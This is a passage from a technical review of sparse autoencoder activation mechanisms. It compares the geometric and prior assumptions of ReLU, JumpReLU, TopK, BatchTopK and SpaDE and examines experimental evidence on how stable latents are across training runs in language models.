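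*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the same three rules from sparsity penalties. The derivation uses only the first step of the classical search for the best coefficients, starting with every coefficient at zero. That step scores how far the activation vector points along each decoder direction, then adjusts the scores according to the penalty. An L1 penalty gives a subtraction, an L0 penalty gives a threshold, and a hard limit of $k$ active coefficients gives TopK. One step is enough to find the best coefficients if the decoder directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, further steps would correct for the overlap, but an SAE takes only one and relies on its trained encoder weights to compensate.

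### Where a latent is active

The encoder determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. For a ReLU latent with encoder direction $w_i$ and offset $b_i$, the region is

$$\{x : w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0\}.$$

A ReLU latent is active on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent is also active on a half-space, because its threshold only moves the boundary. For either kind of latent to be active on every instance of a concept and on nothing else, a flat boundary must separate the concept from everything else in the data. Hindupur and colleagues therefore interpret both mechanisms as assuming that concepts are linearly separable.

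A TopK latent is active when its score is among the $k$ highest. Hindupur and colleagues analyze TopK without encoder offsets, so comparisons of the form $w_i \cdot x \geq w_j \cdot x$ determine which latents are active. Doubling $x$ doubles both sides, so the active latents depend only on the direction of $x$. In a plane with three encoder directions of equal length at 120 degrees to one another and $k = 1$, each latent is active on a wedge of 120 degrees. In more dimensions and with larger $k$, the region where a latent is active is a union of pyramid-shaped pieces that meet at the origin. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle, but two concepts that lie in the same direction at different lengths activate the same latents.

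The point about length depends on the missing offsets. Suppose each latent has an offset of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2$. Its score is then

$$w_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for all latents, so the latents whose $w_i$ is closest to $x$ score highest. A TopK encoder with offsets can therefore select latents by distance, while the version without offsets assumes that concepts are separated by angle.

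TopK also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, because it fixes the number of active latents at $k$. While the same $k$ latents are active, the reconstruction can vary in at most $k$ independent ways. A concept that varies in more ways needs more latents than TopK allows, and one that varies in fewer ways gets latents it does not need. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for some concepts than for others.

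There is evidence that real models violate both kinds of assumption. Hindupur and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace, features that depend on the length of the vector, and a truth feature that needs only one dimension.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call ReLU activation absolute because whether a latent is active depends only on its own score, and TopK activation relative because it also depends on the other latents' scores. By the same definition, JumpReLU is absolute and group-max is relative. BatchTopK is relative during training and becomes absolute once researchers replace the shared budget with a fixed threshold.

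This distinction affects how to interpret an inactive latent. An inactive ReLU latent has a low score, but an inactive TopK latent may have a high score and still rank below the top $k$. Zhang and colleagues describe a TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B in which one latent responded to tokens with an "s" near the start but was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with "s". They found that such latents in TopK SAEs mostly had positive scores on the tokens they missed but ranked below the top $k$. Someone who looked only at the active latents would conclude that the model had not represented the letter.

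### Priors on the activations

Receptive fields do not distinguish ReLU from JumpReLU, but the penalties used in training do. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret each penalty as a prior, which is a probability distribution over activations before anyone has looked at the data. Their argument goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding. By Bayes' rule, the most probable code for an activation vector minimizes

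$$-\log P(x \mid z) - \log P(z).$$

If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise, the first term is the squared error, up to constants. The second term then corresponds to the sparsity penalty, so we can derive $P(z)$ from the penalty.

The L1 penalty corresponds to assuming that every latent's activation follows the same Laplace distribution, independently of the others. The density of this distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, but only the positive half applies to ReLU latents because they cannot be negative. With half the squared error and a penalty of $0.6\sum_i |z_i|$, as in the shrinkage example, the density is proportional to $e^{-0.6 z_i}$. An activation of 0.8 is then $e^{0.6 \times 2.2} \approx 3.7$ times as probable as one of 3.0. Shrinkage follows from this higher probability of small activations, so it distorts the activations unless strong ones really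 are much rarer than weak ones.

An L0 penalty corresponds to an on/off prior, in which each additional active latent makes a code less probable by the same factor, however strongly that latent is active. All sets with the same number of active latents are equally probable, and so are all activation strengths up to some limit. TopK fixes the number of active latents at exactly $k$ for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average.

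Under the Bayesian reading, the L1 prior does not describe a world in which most concepts are absent, because a random draw from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. Zeros appear only when one selects the single most probable code. Lubana and colleagues also leave the encoder's limits out of the prior, so the formulas describe what the loss favors rather than what a trained encoder produces.

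None of these priors specifies which concepts go together. Under them, a latent for court names is as likely to be active alongside one for legal citations as one for cake recipes. TopK also makes each latent less likely to be active when another one is. With six latents and $k = 2$, each is active with probability 1/3, but once one is active, the probability for each of the others falls to 1/5. This difference is tiny in a large dictionary with a small $k$.

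Hindupur, Lubana and their colleagues do not discuss group-max, but I infer from its rule that the same reasoning applies. If scores are positive, group-max projects them onto the vectors with one nonzero entry per group. Six latents in three pairs then have 8 possible active sets, compared with 20 if any three of the six could be active. This would suit mutually exclusive alternatives, such as the language of a text, with one latent for each language in a single group. But one latent in every group is always active, so one of the alternatives would always have to apply. Groups are also all the same size, although the number of languages differs from the number of grammatical tenses. Training would also have to place the alternatives in the same group, and nobody has shown that it does.

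| Mechanism | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it suits | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | half-space | linearly separable from the rest | independent activations, small ones more probable |
| JumpReLU with L0 | half-space | linearly separable from the rest | each active latent equally costly at any strength |
| TopK without offsets | union of pyramids meeting at a point | separable by angle, equal in dimension | exactly $k$ active |
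| BatchTopK with a fixed threshold (region and concepts inferred) | half-space | linearly separable from the rest | $k$ active on average |
| Group-max without offsets (inferred) | one pyramid, bounded by rivals in the same group | mutually exclusive alternatives | exactly one active per group |

### Tests on clusters, a grammar and photographs

Hindupur and colleagues tested their predictions on four kinds of data. In each test, a concept was a labelled group of points, and they measured how well individual latents picked out each group. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's active points that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points on which the latent is active). It reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

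The first dataset had six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with a million points each. The cluster centers alternated between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. A flat boundary can cut off an outer cluster but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. All SAEs had 128 latents. As predicted, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and never more than 0.5 on an inner one.

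Geometry explains only part of that ceiling. The cluster positions allow a half-space that contains one inner cluster, one outer cluster and almost nothing else, which would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. A half-space that contains the whole inner cluster and two others scores 0.5. So no single ReLU latent could have isolated the inner cluster, but training also failed to find the best half-space available.

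The TopK result fits the theory less well. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both the inner and outer clusters, with similar F1 scores, although the best single latent captured the outer cluster quite well. The theory predicts better performance on both because the six clusters are well separated by angle. The choice of $k$ probably explains the discrepancy. Hindupur and colleagues used values from 4 to 64, but two perpendicular directions are enough to describe any point in a plane. They found that TopK had learned such a solution, with two latents that served as a basis for all the data, and its reconstruction error fell well below that of the other SAEs. With at least four active latents available for every point, TopK could reconstruct the data without giving each cluster its own latent. A test with $k = 1$ would have been closer to the conditions under which the theory favors TopK.

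The second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions and had the same total variance. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the six-dimensional cluster needed $k = 8$. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the clusters with more dimensions and stayed below 20% on nearly all of them. This supports the prediction that a fixed count handles concepts of different dimensions badly. Hindupur and colleagues did not test BatchTopK, whose shared budget might remove much of the problem. A cluster that varies equally in 126 of 128 directions is also a strange concept to test a sparse method on, since no dictionary could describe it with a few active latents.

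The third test used a two-layer language model trained on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The SAEs had 256 latents for activation vectors with 128 entries. Parts of speech formed clusters of different dimensionality, and TopK needed different values of $k$ to reconstruct them well. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores than the new design described below, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. An analyst who chose a single sparsity penalty would therefore describe some parts of speech better than others.

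The last test used DINOv2, a large image model, on ten classes of photographs, including tench (a fish), English springers (a dog breed) and gas pumps. F1 scores for ReLU and JumpReLU varied across classes, which Hindupur and colleagues take as a sign that some classes are easier to separate linearly than others. The SAEs had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 entries in the model's activation vectors, so their dictionaries were not overcomplete, whereas SAEs trained on language models usually have overcomplete dictionaries.

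### SpaDE and its own assumption

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE to avoid both problems. SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) gives each latent a prototype, which is a point $w_i$ in activation space, and scores the latent by its squared distance from the input:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax is another projection, and its permitted set is all vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. It subtracts the same amount from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the amount so that the remaining entries sum to one. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and three prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0. The scores are $-0.1$, $-0.4$ and $-2.0$, and subtracting $-0.75$ gives activations of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the second squared distance were 1.5 instead, only the first latent would be active, with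 an activation of 1. The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are about as close as the nearest one.

On the clusters in the plane, SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1.0 for both the inner and the outer cluster. On the clusters of different dimensions, its number of active latents nearly matched the true dimension at one setting. SpaDE also had latents with perfect F1 scores for the parts of speech and for four of the ten image classes. In the grammar experiment, Hindupur and colleagues reported the other SAEs' best results from a range of settings but reused SpaDE's settings from the synthetic clusters, so the comparison, if anything, favored the other SAEs.

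SpaDE drops the other mechanisms' assumptions and instead assumes that concepts are separated by Euclidean distance. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. They also found that in the first experiment, SpaDE's codes split one of the six round clusters into two subclusters that did not exist in the data. When prototypes are spread across a concept, an analyst might report several concepts where the data has one.

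Wang, Zhang and colleagues later used sparsemax without distances in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. They criticize TopK and BatchTopK because researchers must choose $k$ in advance. In their SAE, a transformer-style attention step scores each concept by its similarity to the input, and sparsemax determines how many to keep. In their illustration, a complex image activates six concepts and a simple image activates two. On activations from GPT-2 Small with 3,072 latents, their normalized reconstruction error on web text was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for TopK. Because they changed the encoder and decoder as well as the activation function, the improvement can't be credited to sparsemax alone. Researchers using sparsemax also still have to choose a sparsity level, because multiplying all scores by a constant changes how many latents stay active. SpaDE has the parameter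 $\lambda$ for this reason.

### Does a missed concept disappear?

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a plain-language account of their work, that if a concept lies outside an SAE's geometric bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it". Their experiment suggests a milder effect. ReLU latents were active on the inner clusters but also on others, so the concept was still visible, though no single latent represented it.

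Zhang and colleagues studied whether several latents together can isolate a concept that one latent cannot. They treat a concept as a set of points and ask when the region where all the chosen latents are active contains exactly that set. Their result uses the convex hull of a set, which is the set plus everything between its points. One ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all the other data points. Several ReLU latents can isolate it if no other data points lie in or right up against its hull, because each latent can exclude a different neighbor. A cluster surrounded by other clusters fails the first condition but meets the second. A ring around another concept fails both, because the ring's hull includes its center.

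These conditions only guarantee that suitable latents can exist, so Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs. For each concept, they ranked the latents by F1 score and combined the best ones. On a surrounded cluster in a plane, one ReLU latent scored 0.405 and seven together scored 0.887. For TopK, one latent scored 0.441 and three together scored 0.958. So the code contained most of the information about the "missed" cluster.

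The next experiments used ten image classes and five star ratings from Yelp reviews. ReLU SAEs achieved their best score with more than one latent for 13 of these 15 concepts. When both mechanisms were compared, however, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. TopK had done poorly on clusters, and relative activation may explain the difference. Competing latents limit where a TopK latent is active, so one latent can have several boundaries without the analyst's help.

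Zhang and colleagues used labels to choose which latents to combine, so combining latents recovers a concept only for someone who already knows what to look for. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has more than 700 billion possible triples, and an analyst without labels has no obvious way to tell which ones matter. A list of a model's concepts made by interpreting latents one at a time will still depend on the sparsity mechanism.

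Receptive fields can also suggest relations between concepts that the data doesn't contain. In a test with overlapping synthetic clusters, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest region available in the dictionary that covered each cluster. The regions for inner clusters included 92–95% of the clusters farther out in the same direction, while the regions for outer clusters included only 70–73% of their inner neighbors. A half-space that faces away from the origin has no outer limit, so it includes anything farther out in that direction. If these regions were read as concepts, the inner clusters would look like general categories and the outer ones like special cases, even though the labels had no hierarchy.

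### Clusters or sums?

Hindupur and colleagues use only mutually exclusive concepts in their experiments. A photograph in their data shows either a tench or a gas pump, and a word has one part of speech. They list this as a limitation but maintain that their argument also holds for overlapping concepts. Under superposition, by contrast, features add together, so the activation vector for a French legal text contains both the "French" direction and the "legal" direction.

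Half-spaces seem to suit this kind of data much better. Suppose a French feature points along the first axis of a plane and a legal feature along the second. Ordinary French text has the activation vector (1, 0), strongly legal English text has (0, 3), and strongly legal French text has (1, 3). The boundary $x_1 = 0.5$ separates French from English. Grouping by distance instead puts the two legal texts together, because their vectors are 1 apart, while those of the two French texts are 3 apart. Grouping by angle gives the same result. A SpaDE latent with a compact region would be more likely to represent "strongly legal text" or a particular combination of features than "French".

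The half-space assumption therefore fits the linear representation hypothesis, at least when feature directions are perpendicular. When they overlap, interference can make the assumption false. Take three feature directions of length one, $g_1 = (1, 0)$, $g_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $g_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$. If only the second and third features are active, each with strength 1, the activation vector is (1.2, 0), which lies along $g_1$ although the first feature is absent. No half-space can include (1, 0), where only the first feature is active, while excluding both (0, 0) and (1.2, 0), because (1, 0) lies between them. TopK without offsets can't tell (1, 0) from (1.2, 0) either, since they have the same direction. As in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the sparsest description of (1.2, 0), which is 1.2 times $g_1$, would be wrong.

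How much linear separability fails in a language model depends on how often features with overlapping directions are active together, which is rare if features are rarely active. Data made of mutually exclusive clusters can't show how often this happens. The experiments show that each mechanism fails on data that violates its assumption, but they don't show which assumption language models violate most.

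### What the common mechanisms share

An assumption that all mechanisms share is harder to detect than one that differs between them, because switching from ReLU to TopK will not reveal it.

These SAEs all share a linear decoder. SpaDE and the sparsemax design of Wang and colleagues change the encoder but still rebuild activations as weighted sums. If a network combined two variables in some other way, they would all have to approximate the result with sums.

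The mechanisms also share the squared reconstruction error. In the Bayesian reading, it corresponds to noise that is equally strong in every direction and independent of the code. An error of a given size therefore counts the same whether or not later layers use the direction it lies in. Leaving out a variable that barely changes the activation vectors adds little to the loss, even if the variable matters greatly to the network, so training may never assign it a latent.

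Zhu and colleagues argue that requiring activations to be non-negative splits two-sided concepts, so that an axis running from "male" to "female" needs two latents with opposite directions. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. On input A with $k = 3$, it keeps $-1.0$ instead of 0.8 as the third score, which lowers the squared error from 1.34 to 0.98. In a language model, Zhu and colleagues found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) later introduced a two-sided version of JumpReLU, which also allows negative activations.

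In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 16,384 signed latents and an L0 of 64, explained variance was between 0.8 percentage points lower and 2.2 points higher than with 32,768 non-negative latents. In a blinded audit, the two sides of a signed latent rarely had meanings that anyone could name as opposites, so the similar explained variance may reflect unrelated concepts sharing a direction rather than two-sided concepts. Interventions gave more support to two-sided concepts, since a single signed latent could push the model's behavior both ways, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative latents could not. Whether "male" and "female" count as one concept or two in the dictionary thus depends on whether its latents are signed, and these experiments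 do not settle which count is true of the model.

Lastly, the standard mechanisms treat each position in a text separately. Lubana and colleagues show that for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, the prior over a sequence of $T$ codes is a product with one identical factor per position:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

Under the prior, the concepts at one token therefore give no information about those at the next, and the number of active concepts has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

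They found that activations in two language models fit neither claim. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activation vectors at a given position grew steadily through the text, and the vectors from the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of the variance at a position. With an independent prior, the loss doesn't reward a description for staying stable from token to token, though correlated data can still produce correlated codes.

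To see whether this mattered, Lubana and colleagues compared SAEs with their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, which predicts as much of each activation vector as it can from the preceding context, then describes the remainder with an ordinary sparse code. They split the activations into a part that changes slowly over a text and a part that changes quickly, and measured how similar each method's codes were to each part on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity to the slow part was 0.37 for ReLU and 0.35 for both TopK and BatchTopK. Similarity to the fast part was 0.54 for all three. The predictable component of Temporal Feature Analysis had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow part.

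In stories, that component grouped tokens by event, while the SAE codes mostly grouped them by which word they were. The component also recovered the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The SAE codes reflected the misleading first reading, even though language models can parse such sentences correctly.

On this measure, the choice among ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK made almost no difference, but changing an assumption that all three share made a large one. Temporal Feature Analysis makes its own assumption, that the unpredicted remainders are independent from one position to the next, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may also be wrong.

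## Do different mechanisms find different features in real models?

Hindupur and colleagues scored dictionaries against labeled clusters, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can only compare dictionaries with one another. If TopK and L1-trained SAEs learned the same latents from the same activations, the choice between them would hardly affect which concepts the model appears to have. But even two SAEs with the *same* mechanism learn different latents when training starts from different random weights. A difference between mechanisms is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between such training runs, and most of the published evidence is about differences between runs.

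### Matching latents across dictionaries

The seventh latent in one run has no special relation to the seventh in another, so researchers pair latents by direction. They usually compute the cosine similarity of two decoder directions,

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The simplest method pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second, so several latents can share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the first dictionary contains latents P and Q, the second contains R and S, and the similarities are as follows:

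| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both P and Q are most similar to R. The Hungarian algorithm pairs P with S and Q with R because this gives a higher total similarity (0.6 + 0.8) than pairing P with R and Q with S (0.9 + 0.1). If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the simple method matches both P and Q, while the Hungarian algorithm matches only Q. Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice, since Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with either method.

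The commonly used threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. It is far above chance, since a random direction in a 768-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.15 with its best match among 16,384 other random directions. But it is also lenient, because two latents that each match a third at 0.7 can be perpendicular to each other.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched latents also have similar activations. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and selected the latents that had a match in every other run. The median correlation between such a latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. For these latents, a match at 0.7 usually means that both latents are active on the same tokens.

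### Retraining from a different random start

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A latent counted as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same latent in the other SAE for both encoder and decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

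Most latents had either a close counterpart in another SAE or nothing similar. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description accurately predicted where it was active. The latent paired with it in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE might never have reported the country-name concept.

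On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across random initializations than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. TopK SAEs shared fewer latents as $k$ increased and more with longer training.

### Ninety-six autoencoders for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. All of them saw the same billion activation vectors in the same order. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7:

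$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}.$$

A latent counts as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs with other mechanisms on the same layer, using the same number of latents. One mechanism, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

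| Mechanism | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
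| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At an L0 of about 60, the L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. The cruder reconstruction may explain some of this stability, but the other rows suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with $k = 32$ explain nearly the same share of the variance, yet 76% of the L1 latents are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK latents. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 and TopK with $k = 80$ explain exactly the same share of the variance, but a higher proportion of the JumpReLU latents are stable.

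TopK and BatchTopK are almost indistinguishable. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the fixed budget causes most of the dependence on the random start, whether it applies to each input or to a whole batch. A larger budget also made TopK less stable. Lim and colleagues saw a much steeper decline in Pythia-70M, where 64% of latents were stable across three runs at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. At the largest budget, most latents were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

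The JumpReLU result is less certain than the L1 result. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs with an L1-style penalty, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalized only the number of active latents. The extra stability may come from the penalty rather than the threshold. For what appears to be the same TopK setting, Gerasimov and colleagues report 52.2% stable latents in the table but 44.7% in a separate comparison of models and layers. This difference of 7.5 percentage points is almost as large as the 10-point gap between TopK and JumpReLU.

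### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents matter by setting randomly chosen latents to zero. Unstable latents are active less often and less strongly, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance or the language model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

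The two groups also differed in content. Automatically written descriptions of unstable latents often concerned spelling, such as words that start with "wr". Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

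Unstable latents still have some structure, however. Two SAEs could find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions, so that no direction in one matched a direction in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such shared subspaces. By a measure that gives less weight to rarely used dimensions, the unstable latents occupied 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large samples of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also captured much of the variation among the unstable latents in another.

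This agreement is weaker than it may sound, because 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, and even a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 59% of an arbitrary vector's squared length. Unstable latents can lie in the same large region and still represent different concepts.

An artificial dataset shows more clearly how the effect can arise. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. They added eight features together to make each activation vector, then trained TopK SAEs on these vectors. Latents for the 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run and matched the true directions. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched poorly. An analyst could not have identified these 20 features from any single dictionary, even though they were built into the data.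 The experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbors in the dictionary were more likely to reappear in their TopK SAEs. Closeness to neighbors predicted stability better than any of the five other statistics they tried. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that latents in a crowded region are interchangeable, which implies that they should be less stable, as Lim and colleagues had expected. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, and the agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, which suggests that the matches weren't just due to having more latents nearby.

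Gerasimov and colleagues also used the stable latents to build a new dictionary. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as a standard TopK SAE. It scored slightly higher on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly lower on two tests of how well latents separate concepts. High stability therefore doesn't require worse reconstruction, as the L1 results might suggest it does, but this method requires training several SAEs. During the further training, some latents drifted toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

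### Why an L1 penalty makes latents more repeatable

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) traced part of the difference between TopK and L1 to massive activations, which are a few entries of the activation vector that take extremely large values on certain tokens in many language models. Because of these entries, a single direction contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

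Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the vector $10v$, where $v$ is this dominant direction and has length one. A single latent along $v$ with an activation of 10 does it perfectly. So do two latents with the directions

$$\frac{v + u}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{v - u}{\sqrt{2}},$$

each with an activation of about 7.07, where $u$ is any direction of length one perpendicular to $v$. The $u$ parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error and fit easily into a budget of 64 latents, so TopK's loss is the same for both, and for every choice of $u$. The random start can then decide which solution training reaches. Under an L1 penalty the solutions differ, because the activations sum to 10 in the first case and 14.14 in the second.

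Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with and without an added L1 penalty, keeping other settings fixed. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. The share of the 50 most important latents that had a match in another run rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 94.9% with the strongest penalty. The average number of active latents (L0) changed only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Since neither change can explain the increase in matches, this is unusually clean evidence that a sparsity penalty affects which latents an SAE learns.

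With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, so the SAEs did not simply settle on the one-latent solution. The share of these latents with a match in another run also rose, from 3% to 72%. The penalty therefore changed what the dictionary contained as well as making it more repeatable.

Delisle and Tan repeated the measurement with five mechanisms on eight models. How much the mechanism mattered for repeatability depended heavily on the model. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match was 5.5% for TopK, 11% for Gated SAEs, 11.5% for JumpReLU, 17.5% for BatchTopK and 100% for ReLU with L1. The L1 penalty in the Gated SAEs applied only to the gate. When Delisle and Tan also penalized the activations that enter the reconstruction, the share rose from 11% to 98%. On Gemma 2 9B, where the dominant direction is weaker,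 TopK and BatchTopK both reached 90% and ReLU with L1 reached 95%.

The result also depends on how researchers prepare the data. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, ordinary TopK SAEs shared 73% to 99.5% of their top 50 latents in the models where sharing had been low. The low sharing was therefore partly due to training TopK on unprocessed activations, not to TopK alone. Across whole dictionaries, though, sharing remained between 44% and 68%.

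These findings can be right even though Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter little, because the unstable latents that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability. But analysts often study the most important latents first, and in the affected models those are the least repeatable.

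### Stable latents can still be wrong

A latent that reappears in every run doesn't necessarily match a feature of the model. Principal components, for example, are the same in every run apart from their sign, but that does not make them the model's concepts. In the earlier example where two overlapping features produced a vector along a third feature's direction, the sparsest description was wrong, and a method that always finds the sparsest description would make the same error in every run. The high stability of L1-trained SAEs therefore doesn't show that they match the model's features better than TopK SAEs do.

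Stability also depends on training length. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the overlap between runs rose with training, reaching 20% after 200 million activation vectors at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9. But for two SAEs with the same starting weights and different data orders, the overlap fell to 30%. If one mechanism needs more training than another, its slower learning could look like instability when the two are compared at equal training time. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable in the main TopK setting of Gerasimov and colleagues.

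Stability is more useful as a check on interpretability scores. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still received high automatic interpretability scores, perhaps because even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. But few of these latents were stable, whereas a large group of latents from the trained GPT-2 was stable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. A plausible description of a latent is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the concept, and reappearance across runs is somewhat better.

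Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the reverse control, an SAE with random weights on a trained model. Descriptions of its latents predicted the latents' activations much less accurately than descriptions of trained latents did, but clearly better than chance.

### The missing comparison

All the percentages so far describe agreement between runs that use the same mechanism, so they don't show whether TopK and L1 find the same latents. The half of a TopK dictionary that reappears in every run might also be the stable part of the L1 dictionary, or the two dictionaries might have little in common.

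To find out, researchers would need to train several SAEs with each mechanism on the same activations, with the same number of latents and a similar L0. They could then measure the overlap between runs that use the same mechanism and between runs that use different ones. Suppose TopK runs overlapped with each other by 50% and L1 runs by 80%. If a TopK run and an L1 run also overlapped by about 50%, a TopK dictionary would resemble an L1 dictionary as much as it resembles another TopK dictionary, and the random start would explain most of the difference. If they overlapped by 10%, the mechanism would explain much of it. None of the studies above reports this comparison, and direct measurements appear to be scarce.

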